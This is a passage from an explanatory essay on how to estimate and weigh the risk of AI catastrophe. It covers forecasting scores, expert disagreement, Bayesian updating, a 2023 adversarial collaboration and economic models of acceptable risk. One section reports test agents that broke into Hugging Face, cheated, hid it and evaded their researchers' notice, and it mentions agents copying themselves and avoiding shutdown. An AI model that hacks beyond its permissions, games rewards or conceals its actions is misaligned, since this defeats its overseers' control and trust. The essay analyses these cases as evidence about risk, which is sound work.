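These figures leave out constant factors. With the constants included, the logarithmic figure gets larger. G's floor of 1% costs an average of 0.01²/4, or 0.000025 points, per question. A forecaster's score on a single question has a standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies by chance, of 0.5 points. If F and G each answer *N* different questions, the gap between their average scores has a standard deviation of √(0.5/*N*). F has a 95% chance of being ahead when

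0.000025 = 1.645 × √(0.5/*N*)

which gives an *N* of about 2 billion. The same method gives about 2 trillion for the Brier rule.

But nearly all of this luck comes from F and G answering different questions, so one may get an easier set. Tournaments usually give everyone the same questions. F and G then score exactly the same on 99 questions out of 100, so the luck on those cancels out and only the remaining questions matter. F then needs roughly 100,000 questions in total under either rule.

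Out of 100,000 questions, about 1,000 concern events with a true probability below 1%. G gives each of these events a 1% chance, and so expects about ten to happen. Their true probabilities average 0.5%, so about five will. That difference is usually large enough to show up in the scores, so an organiser who asked only about very unlikely events could skip the other 99,000 questions.

So the flaw is detectable, although Narayanan and Kapoor call it "simply empirically undetectable". A thousand questions about rare events is still nearly six times as many as the 2022 tournament asked in all, but a larger exaggeration would show up with fewer questions. If one forecaster gives 300 separate events a 1% chance each, another gives each a one-in-a-million chance, and none of them happens, the first forecaster's numbers look doubtful, because they implied only a 5% chance of that result. Such a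 test would reveal a general habit of overrating rare events, but would miss the error of someone who judges earthquakes and bank failures well and is wrong only about AI.

### When equals disagree

Sometimes none of this evidence favours one expert over the other. Philosophers call two people peers on a question if they are equally well informed and equally good at judging it. David Christensen gives the example of two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. According to the conciliatory view of disagreement, if both have been right equally often in the past, each should now think the other's answer about as likely as their own. Adam Elga defends a strict version, on which a person should give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own. Before the friends compared answers, neither had any reason to expect to be right more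 often when they disagreed, and the fact that they now disagree doesn't give them one.

On the steadfast view, a person can sometimes keep their opinion when an equally able person disagrees. Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that what someone should believe depends on the evidence, so a person who has judged it correctly need not change their mind just because a peer has judged it badly. He later accepted that a peer's opinion is evidence too, but still thought that the original evidence counts. If two people both misread weak evidence as strong, splitting the difference between their opinions would still overrate it.

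Full conciliation would have moved the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters to somewhere between 1% and 2%. Few moved much. They may have been stubborn, but they may also have doubted that the other side were their peers. Elga himself says that opponents on a question like abortion disagree about so many connected matters that neither has grounds to count the other as equally reliable. AI may be similar. Field found that opinions came in clusters. Those who saw future AIs as tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could turn them off and that others exaggerated the danger.

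The steadfast view is of little use to an outsider. It allows an expert who has judged the evidence correctly to keep their opinion when another expert disagrees, but the outsider can't tell which expert has judged it correctly. Unless Goldman's five kinds of evidence favour one expert, the outsider has to take both opinions into account.

### Combining several estimates

Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The mean of their estimates is 23% and the median is 5%. The geometric mean of the odds, which Bates used, corresponds to a probability of 6%.

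The mean is right for someone who thinks that one of the five experts has the correct probability and that each is equally likely to be right. The lorry driver who didn't know which kind of bridge lay ahead was in a similar position. But high answers can dominate the mean, as they did in the AI Impacts survey. If the most worried expert had said 30% instead of 90%, the mean would have been 11%.

The median is better for reporting what a typical expert thinks, or when some answers may be careless or mischievous. It would stay at 5% whether the highest estimate was 21% or 99.99%. That can mislead someone deciding what to do, because the median doesn't reflect how bad things could be if the most worried expert is right.

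The geometric mean of odds suits a group who start from different opinions but agree about how to interpret new evidence. Suppose they all learn something that is ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Everyone multiplies their odds by ten, so the geometric mean of the odds also rises tenfold, which takes the combined probability from 6% to about 40%. The result is the same whether the experts update before or after their estimates are combined. With the ordinary mean of their probabilities, combining first gives 75% and updating first gives 43%. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to estimates near zero. If the least worried expert had said one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the original 6% would have been 0.4%, while the ordinary mean would hardly have changed, and a single estimate of exactly zero would have made the geometric mean zero.

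All three methods go wrong if the experts have separate evidence that points the same way. The two independent experts who were each right 80% of the time together justified a credence of 94%, but any average of 80% and 80% is 80%.

Giving every expert equal weight is also a choice. If an outsider learns that the experts who said 20% and 90% both got their views from the same book, the outsider could reasonably count them as one vote at their average, 55%. The mean of the four votes is then 15% instead of 23%.

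## How much new evidence should change an estimate

A person who has combined the experts' opinions into one estimate still has to decide how much to change it when new evidence arrives. People who doubt the extinction claim often cite the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan made it famous in his 1980 television series *Cosmos*, but the idea is much older.

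### From Hume to Sagan

In 1748 the philosopher David Hume argued that nobody should believe a report of a miracle unless it would be a greater miracle for the report to be false. Witnesses often lie or make mistakes, so a false report is nearly always the better explanation. Hume also mentioned an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports he heard of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned well, because nothing in his experience resembled water turning solid, but the reports were true.

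Laplace illustrated this in an 1814 essay with an urn that holds 999 black balls and one white one. A witness who is right nine times in ten sees a ball drawn and says it was white. In 10,000 such draws, about ten balls would be white, and the witness would correctly report nine of them. The other 9,990 would be black, and he would wrongly call 999 of them white. Only nine of his 1,008 reports of a white ball would be true, which is less than 1%.

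Suppose the same witness reports that number 79 won a lottery with 1,000 numbers. That result was just as improbable beforehand, but the report is 90% likely to be true because a mistaken witness could have named any of 999 wrong numbers and would very rarely name 79.

Both cases follow the rule for multiplying odds, known as Bayes' rule after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes:

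odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false)

The likelihood ratio is one of the two probabilities on the right divided by the other. For the white ball it is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, which raises odds of 1 to 999 only to 9 to 999. For the lottery it is about 9,000, which raises the same odds to about 9 to 1. "Extraordinary evidence" therefore means evidence with a very high likelihood ratio, and an event as ordinary as a man reading out a lottery number can provide it.

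### Improbable claims and alarming ones

"Extraordinary" can also mean shocking, but a shocking claim needs unusually strong evidence only if it is also improbable. A diagnosis of cancer in a man of seventy is alarming, but the disease is common at that age and an ordinary biopsy is enough to establish it. A claim to have shuffled a pack of cards into perfect order by chance alarms nobody, but it needs far better evidence because it is so unlikely.

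Bayes' rule has no term for how bad an outcome would be, so people should not raise or lower their estimate of the chance of extinction because it would be terrible. The stakes affect how hard people should look for evidence and how probable a danger must be before they act. A head teacher may empty a school after a bomb threat while still believing that it is almost certainly a hoax.

Whether the extinction claim is improbable as well as alarming depends on the starting probability, and the past cases people compare with AI give very different ones. Suppose three people with different starting points see evidence that is five times likelier if AI will cause a catastrophe than if it won't:

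| Credence before | Odds before | Odds after | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 5 to 999 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 5 to 99 | 4.8% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 5 to 4 | 56% |

All three people have responded equally to the evidence, though the first may look stubborn next to the third. The first would need five independent pieces of evidence this strong to get above 50%, since four would raise their estimate to only 38%.

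### What sceptics and worriers said would change their minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in April and May 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI what evidence would change their minds. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The organisers found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

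For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worrier spent 31. Psychologists call this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's position fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds.

They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which they defined more narrowly than Bostrom did. Their definition covered only extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years, so permanent disempowerment alone did not count.

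The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worrier's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worriers lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, so the sceptics' arguments explain little of the fall. By the end, each side could accurately list the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the remaining gap.

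Participants also forecast events that could happen by 2030, and said what they would believe about catastrophe if each one did. These were among the most informative for each group:

| Group | Event by 2030 | Chance it gave the event | Its estimate of catastrophe if the event happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worriers | At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% |
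| Worriers | Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% |
| Worriers | Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% |
| Sceptics | The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% |
| Sceptics | Superforecasters become over 90% sure that a technology able to kill everyone will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% |
| Sceptics | An AI deliberately sways a democratic election on its own | 0.3% | 1% |

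Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. The median sceptic would not have changed their estimate at all if the alignment researchers had become less worried.

The best question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a test. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and would have raised their estimate of catastrophe to 1% if it happened. The median worrier gave it a 25% chance and would have lowered theirs to about 23% if it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents 22.7 percentage points apart, the answer would narrow the gap by an average of 1.2 points, or about 5%.

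Differences in general worldview may not explain the other 95%. Nobody asked the participants what they would think after several surprises together, and part of the dispute was about timing. The median worrier expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years, with worriers giving a 40% probability and sceptics a 30% probability to severe harm from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population.

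Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics and the worriers disagreed about more than AI, though they did not measure how much of the gap between the groups these other differences explained. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worriers gave those arguments more weight, and started from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

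### The Hugging Face break-in as evidence

One of the 2023 questions was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system by 2030 because it had sought power. The median worrier gave this a 30% chance and the median sceptic 5%. Autonomous hacking was among the qualifying behaviours, so the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents partly fits the question. The fit is loose because stopping a test is not the same as disabling a model.

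If we treat those forecasts as the chance of such an incident on each side's picture of AI, the likelihood ratio is six in favour of the worriers' picture. But catastrophe is far from certain even on that picture. Suppose an outsider thinks the two pictures equally likely, and gives catastrophe a 25% chance on the worriers' picture and 0.1% on the other. The incident would raise the outsider's overall estimate from 12.6% to 21.4%, and no amount of similar evidence could push it above 25%. The participants expected to change their own estimates even less. Their median forecasts imply that the event in the question would have multiplied each group's odds on catastrophe by only about 1.6, though they made these forecasts in ten minutes.

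Worriers can say they already expected AI systems to seek more access than people gave them, because of instrumental convergence. In 2023 several sceptics accepted that this was possible but said nobody had demonstrated it. One argued that a system short of superintelligence "cannot deceive humans well and will be detected". According to Insider.gr's Greek report of a Bloomberg article, the OpenAI researchers who ran the July test did not know what their agents were doing. That counts against his prediction, although people eventually found out.

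The two sceptical writers in Breakthrough Journal find the agents' behaviour unsurprising. Training had rewarded the agents for cheating when nobody noticed, so they learned to cheat and cover it up. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a poorly secured test environment, and switched off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products. On this account, AI that will never threaten humanity would probably have done much the same.

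People can agree on the facts and still use different likelihood ratios. A worrier might give a particular incident a 60% chance of happening if AI is heading for catastrophe and 12% if it isn't, for a ratio of five. A sceptic might say 60% and 50%, for a ratio of 1.2. Someone who started with a 1% estimate of catastrophe would move to 4.8% with the first ratio, but only to 1.2% with the second.

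Both sides could be fooling themselves, because it is easy to call something predictable after it has happened. Companies also run many tests, and if each of 1,000 independent tests had a one in 1,000 chance of going this badly, the chance of at least one such incident would be 63%. But the explanation in Breakthrough Journal is less reassuring than its writers suggest. People worried about AI have feared for years that developers would unknowingly reward bad behaviour that looked good, and a more capable system trained the same way could learn the same habits.

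The break-in is better evidence that companies struggle to control AI than that AI will kill everyone. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance to his third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use. Raising that to 60% and keeping his other figures would increase his overall estimate from 5.1% to 7.7%. Even raising it to 100% would give only 12.8%. The break-in is much weaker evidence about whether people could regain control after a disaster.

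Such behaviour would be weak evidence about extinction if it disappeared once developers stopped rewarding it. It would be stronger evidence if released products behaved this way with their safeguards on, or if agents kept evading people who were trying to stop them. A Breakthrough Journal article reports no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems during the year. These breaches make a single badly run test a less convincing explanation, but they aren't hundreds of independent pieces of evidence, because the companies train their models in similar ways.

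How much a reader should adjust an estimate also depends on when it was made. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the Delphi study's one-in-five figure alongside news of the break-in, but the experts had answered in late 2025, so a reader could reasonably raise their figure to account for the break-in. Hubinger presumably knew about the break-in when he published his 10% estimate in September, so adjusting his figure for it would probably count the same evidence twice.

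### Whether anything could prove the claim wrong

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must rule out something people could observe. Critics say the extinction claim fails this test, since nobody would be left to confirm it and survival would not refute it. They are largely right when the claim is only a probability. Surviving the next ten years is only 1.11 times as likely if the risk over that period is 0.1% as it is if the risk is 10%, so survival would barely help to choose between the two estimates.

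The reasons behind an estimate are easier to test than the estimate itself. The worried participants in the 2023 project named several events that would lower their estimates. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) lists 75 forecasting questions relevant to AI risk, written after interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters.

Bayes' rule provides another check, because if seeing something would raise a person's estimate, failing to see it must lower the estimate. One worrier in the 2023 project started at 22.9% and gave METR a 31.5% chance of finding the dangerous capabilities. Their estimate would rise to 30.5% if it did and fall to 19.4% if it didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible estimates average 22.9%, which matches the starting estimate, as the rule requires.

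Some arguments about AI fail this check. If bad behaviour in tests is evidence that an AI is dangerous, good behaviour has to be at least slight evidence that it is safe. Yet a person might say that both show the danger is real, because an AI that behaves well is hiding its intentions. The possibility of deception is a good reason to be only slightly reassured by good behaviour, but it doesn't make good behaviour evidence of danger.

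Sceptics can also claim too much from one event. In *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a Slovene version of an MIT Technology Review article, Lovely writes that OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. David Sacks, then President Trump's main adviser on AI, said that the predictions of doom had been wrong. A disappointing model is evidence against a catastrophe soon, because it suggests slower progress, but it is only weak evidence about what would happen if people later built a superintelligence.

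### What smaller disasters reveal about larger ones

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, launched in 2026 with Philip Tetlock's involvement, forecasts small losses from AI as well as very large ones. According to Harford, its AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They estimate an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050.

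If losses of a billion pounds turn out to be much more common than the forecasters expected, that will be a reason to distrust the forecasters' low estimates for larger disasters too. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found them significantly worse at conditional questions, such as what would happen to the economy if a certain party won an election. Their skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to unprecedented disasters either.

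If disasters become three times rarer with each tenfold rise in deaths, those that kill at least 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, will be about 650 times rarer than those that kill at least a thousand. If they become ten times rarer with each tenfold rise, the larger disasters will be 800,000 times rarer. A handful of small disasters would not be enough to show which pattern is right, or whether the same pattern holds for the largest disasters.

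How much a small disaster should change an estimate also depends on its cause. The Harvard Gazette interviewed Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a "pre-mortem" on AI-assisted terrorism, an exercise in imagining that an attack has happened and working out how to prevent it. The paper covers attacks that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Casper expects the AI involved to be either a poorly protected commercial model or one that anybody can download. Such an attack would teach people a lot about misuse and safeguards, but very little about whether an AI would try to take power for itself.

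Small disasters can also make large ones less likely, if people respond well. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to spend about an hour considering two AI disasters with a rising death toll, the median worrier said these would lower their estimate of existential catastrophe to 17%. In a ten-minute version of a similar question, the median worrier's estimate rose to 37%. Both answers are reasonable because such disasters would show that AI was dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting.

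An AI capable of taking permanent control might not cause any small disasters first, because a failed attempt would alert people. A person who starts at 1% and wants to be 95% sure before acting needs evidence that is about 1,900 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. For a danger that gives no earlier warning, the takeover itself might be the only evidence that strong. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt the estimates, accept part of this point. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the 2026 Normal Tech repost of their essay, they write that by the time there is concrete evidence "it may be too late". They add that governments still have to set priorities among speculative dangers, and that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion, for example.

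## Weighing very large benefits against a chance of extinction

Someone who has estimated the danger of AI still has to decide whether its benefits are worth the risk. People who promise those benefits are rarely asked the questions put to people who give a p(doom), such as how likely the outcome is, by when, and under what conditions.

### Faster growth, cures and longer lives

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made some of the strongest claims about AI's benefits. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad its risks could be. His main prediction, quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), is that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He also suggested that life expectancy could double to 150. According to an extract at AI for Less Suffering,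 he called this "on trend" because life expectancy had risen from about 40 to 75 during the twentieth century.

The twentieth-century rise in life expectancy is a weak argument that people will live to 150, because much of it came from saving infants and children, which can happen only once. Reaching 150 would require slowing ageing itself, and nobody yet has a proven way to do that. Amodei also gives no probability for his prediction, and its 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists, so a decade without cures would not refute it. He also has an interest in the matter, since promising cures promotes AI better than warning about it does.

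Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in economics in 2024, expects far less. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates the gain by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. According to MIT Sloan, he thinks AI will be able to do only about 5% of tasks profitably within ten years. If it made those tasks a fifth cheaper, the economy would gain 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate as extra output of 1.1% to 1.6% over the whole decade.

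The two men are mostly answering different questions. Acemoglu's method covers AI that makes existing work cheaper. Growiec and Prettner argue that it fails once AI also does research, because each discovery can then speed up the next. Developments since 2024 haven't settled the matter. By 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, so 5% may prove too low, at least for software. But writing code faster is a much smaller achievement than curing cancer or doubling a country's economic growth.

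### How much risk extra income can justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept if the large benefits of AI are real. He imagines an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra income loses its value to people who already have plenty.

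Economists describe this with a utility function, which gives a number for how good life is at each level of consumption, meaning what a person spends on goods and services. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero and today's average American consumption, *c*, at 1. His function is

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − *γ*)/(1 − *γ*)

A higher *γ* means extra income loses value faster. When *γ* is 1, the function becomes *ū* + log *c*, and every doubling of income adds the same amount of utility. The constant *ū* makes life better than death, and Jones chooses it to fit estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year.

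| Consumption (today's US average = 1) | Utility if *γ* = 1 | Utility if *γ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 6.75 |
| 55 | 10 | 6.98 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7 |

In his first model, the AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year that people use it. A year of life is worth six years' consumption, so the risk from another year of use is equivalent to losing 0.01 × 6, or 6%, of a year's consumption. Using the AI for that year raises consumption by 10%, so people should continue. As they get richer, though, life becomes more valuable relative to extra income, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

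With *γ* at 1, people should stop only after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have run a 33% total risk of extinction. With *γ* at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, each year brings a loss of 12% and a gain of 10%, so they should never start with either value of *γ*. Jones says he made up both annual risks as illustrations.

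His second model has a single risk at the moment people adopt the AI. These are the highest risks worth taking for different benefits:

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 1, infinite income justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing, and many economists prefer values above 1. When *γ* is 2, infinite income raises utility only from 6 to 7, so it could justify at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction. Jones's limit is half that, because incomes would have kept growing without AI.

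### Why longer lives matter more than income

The ceiling on utility limits the value of extra income but not of extra years of life. Jones assumes that without AI 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100, and that AI might halve that rate and raise life expectancy to 200. He also counts each year as worth 1% less than the one before. Adding this discount to the death rate makes a person's future worth about 1/0.02, or 50 good years. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67. Someone could therefore accept a 25% chance of immediate death in return for the lower death rate and be no worse off, since 0.75 × 67 is about 50. Jones (2025) wrote in a set of slides that "each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I.", and that only the total risk matters.

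The high limits therefore depend on the most speculative of the promised benefits. If AI reduced the death rate by a tenth instead of a half, the limit for *γ* = 2 would fall from 29% to just under 10%. Jones also treats the risk as a probability but the benefits as certain for anyone who survives. If survivors had only a 30% chance of getting both the growth and the longer lives, and life otherwise went on as before, the limit would fall to 11%. Jones could reply that an AI too weak to cure cancer is probably too weak to kill everyone, which would lower the risk as well.

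There is also little evidence for explosive growth. An Effective Altruism Forum post that extends Jones's model, and is also titled *The AI Dilemma*, cites a 2021 report by Tom Davidson. He tentatively gave a 30% chance that growth would exceed 30% a year for at least ten years before 2100.

Jones also assumes that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person has the same chance of dying in both cases, but in the second, more than seven billion people survive and can have children. He acknowledges that many people see a difference, and that accounting for it could lower his limits. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* objects more strongly, saying that the model "massively overvalues options that risk extinction".

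Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the limits, depending on whether AI also reduces deaths. When Jones assumes infinite income and sets *γ* at 2, reducing the discount lowers the limit from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same reduction raises the limit from 30% to 91%. With births unchanged, fewer deaths mean the population keeps growing faster, so the future with AI contains far more life. This result also assumes that the death rate never falls without AI, as if ordinary medicine made no further progress.

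### How much to spend on making AI safer

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it less dangerous. He starts with Covid-19, a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. In response, the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output, mostly because people avoided normal activity. American regulators value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head of about $85,000.

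How much of that is worth spending depends on what the money can achieve. In Jones's central case, the risk of extinction over the next ten years is 1%, and safety work could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Even if people care only about themselves, he finds they should spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If safety work could remove only a fifth of the risk, the share of output falls to 5.9%. If people also care about one future generation as large as today's population, it rises to 29.5%.

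Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges he considered reasonable, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output a year, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third of them it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. With his other central figures unchanged, spending stops being worthwhile at a ten-year risk somewhere below 0.3%. The superforecasters' 0.38% covers the whole period to 2100, so their estimate for one decade would probably be too low to justify any spending in this model.

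Nobody has measured how far spending reduces the risk from AI, and the average of 8.1% depends on the range Jones chose for that effect. Gilson (2026) quotes him as saying he can't give an exact figure. His result is a good reason to look for safety work worth funding, but it is too uncertain to set a budget by.

### The economics of p(doom)

Growiec and Prettner accept much less danger than Jones does. They assume that growth of around 30% a year would be possible only if AI took over the main decisions from people, who would otherwise slow everything down. The greatest benefits and the danger therefore come together. Their formula is

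p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

*p*₁ is the chance that someone builds AI that can do all economically valuable work, *p*₂ is the chance that it then takes over, and *p*₃ is the chance that its goals are wrong from the start. If its goals are right at first, *p*₄ is the chance that they later go wrong and nobody can correct them.

If all four probabilities are 50%, p(doom) is 19%. If they are 100%, 30%, 30% and 50%, it is almost the same, at 19.5%. But the chance that an AI takes over and stays benevolent is 6% in the first case and 10.5% in the second, so two people with the same p(doom) can expect quite different benefits. Growiec and Prettner use these numbers only as illustrations and decline to predict which are right. They ask how much risk a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept.

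In their main case, with *γ* at 1.5, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 0.28%. With *γ* at 2, the limit is about 0.001%, thousands of times smaller than Jones's 4.9%. Much of the gap comes from how they measure utility. They set it at zero for someone who consumes barely enough to survive, and their results can be reproduced only if people today consume about 47,000 times that much. They may have entered annual consumption in dollars, which in effect sets the survival level at one dollar a year. People so far above the minimum already have almost all the utility that money can bring, so growth adds very little. If people instead consume 50 times the survival level, the same formulas give a limit of about 9% in the main case.

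Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even with *γ* at 1, it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because 30% growth would return people to today's consumption within seven years. But the calculation assumes that money can remove the whole risk. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and Jones's more cautious model supports this conclusion if the risk is around 1%.

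### Waiting instead of giving up

Jones's limits come from comparing AI now with no AI ever. Many people who want a pause hope to use the technology later, when it is safer. Jones mentions this possibility but leaves it out of the model.

The option to delay makes a large difference. Suppose *γ* is 2, AI would bring 10% growth and halve the death rate, and the risk of extinction is 20%. That risk is below the 29% limit, so using AI now is better than never using it. But in the same model, a ten-year delay loses only about 6% of the value of a future with safe AI, so waiting is better if it reduces the risk from 20% to below about 17%.

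Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* allows much longer delays. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If humanity could last a billion years, one per cent of that future is ten million years. By the same reasoning, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. If later dangers are likely to end humanity soon, as in Thorstad's model, the future at stake is much shorter, which also shortens the delay worth accepting.

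People who would die during a delay can reply that they have no share in that future. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would have saved half of them, a ten-year delay would result in 300 million more deaths, about as many as the expected deaths from an extinction risk of just under 4%. Anyone who counts only people now alive should therefore accept the delay only if it reduces the risk by at least roughly four percentage points. The figure would be lower if they counted years of life, since most of those who die each year are old and extinction would also kill the young. Bostrom accepted in the same paper that someone who cares only about existing people has reason to want speed as well as safety.

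Neither calculation can show how much safer ten years would make AI. The gain could be much more than four points if researchers used the time to learn how to align a superintelligence, which Hubinger says Anthropic doesn't yet know how to do. There could be no gain if only one country paused.

### Who gains, who bears the risk and who agreed to it

Extinction would kill everyone, but people would not share the benefits equally. In Jones's first model with *γ* at 2, the average American should accept up to a 1.7% annual risk of extinction for 10% growth. Someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4%, because extra money is worth more to them, while someone who consumes twice as much should accept only 0.8%. Age also matters, since a person of 80 has roughly a one in 20 chance of dying within a year and might gamble on a quick cure, while a healthy child has little to gain from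 hurrying.

These figures are based on everyone's income growing at the same rate. Acemoglu predicts that AI will widen the gap between income from capital, such as shares and property, and income from work. A worker whose pay didn't rise would still face the risk of extinction, but would benefit only from the cures they could afford.

The people deciding how fast to build AI may also be unusually willing to take risks. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few company heads and political leaders will probably choose for everyone, and that competition may push them to take risks they would rather avoid. A company's owners could collect much of the profit while making up only a tiny share of the people who might die. Jones expects companies left to themselves to make choices that are bad for society, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

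A patient may reasonably choose an operation with a 5% risk of death, but a surgeon who performs it without asking does wrong even if it succeeds. On this view, an AI company can't justify endangering people just by showing that the gamble is good for them on average. But no company could get eight billion people to agree, and if one refusal were enough to stop a project, there would be no power stations or airports. Pausing AI development would also harm people who never agreed to the pause, including patients who might otherwise have lived long enough to be cured.

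Letting elected governments decide, the usual answer to this problem, works badly here because people can vote out only their own government, and an AI built in one country could kill people in all the others. Governments can at least end a pause that turns out to be a mistake, although too late for anyone who has died in the meantime.

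## Very small probabilities and very large stakes

Bostrom, Gowers and Jones all multiply the value of an outcome by its probability. This method allows the probability to be absurdly small. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion people has the same expected value as saving 1,000 people for certain, and so does a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. Someone who promises a large enough outcome can therefore make almost any sacrifice look worthwhile, however unlikely the outcome is. Critics often say that people who worry about AI have fallen for an argument of this kind.

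### From Pascal's wager to Pascal's mugging

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in his *Pensées*, published posthumously in 1669, that someone unsure whether God exists should live as a believer. If God exists, the believer gains infinite happiness, and if not, the believer loses only some worldly pleasures. A billionth of infinity is still infinite, so almost any credence in God is enough. The usual reply is that there are other possible gods. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, mentions a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven. Belief and disbelief then both offer a chance of an infinite reward, so comparing their expected rewards gives no reason to prefer either.

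In 1713 the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described a puzzle about money, now known as the St Petersburg game. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. It pays £2 if that happens on the first toss, £4 if it happens on the second, £8 on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds £1 to the expected value:

(1/2 × £2) + (1/4 × £4) + (1/8 × £8) + … = £1 + £1 + £1 + …

The expected payout is infinite, so a person who cares only about expected money should pay any price to play. Yet half of all games pay £2, and only one in 512 pays more than £1,000. If the casino has only £1 billion to pay out, the expected value drops to about £31, because the rest came from prizes too large for any casino to pay.

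Both puzzles involve infinity, which could be where they go wrong, but Yudkowsky's mugging uses only finite numbers. A stranger demands $5 and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Even 3^^^3, a much smaller number, is a tower of more than seven trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by a decimal with as many zeros after the point as the Bible has letters would hardly reduce it.

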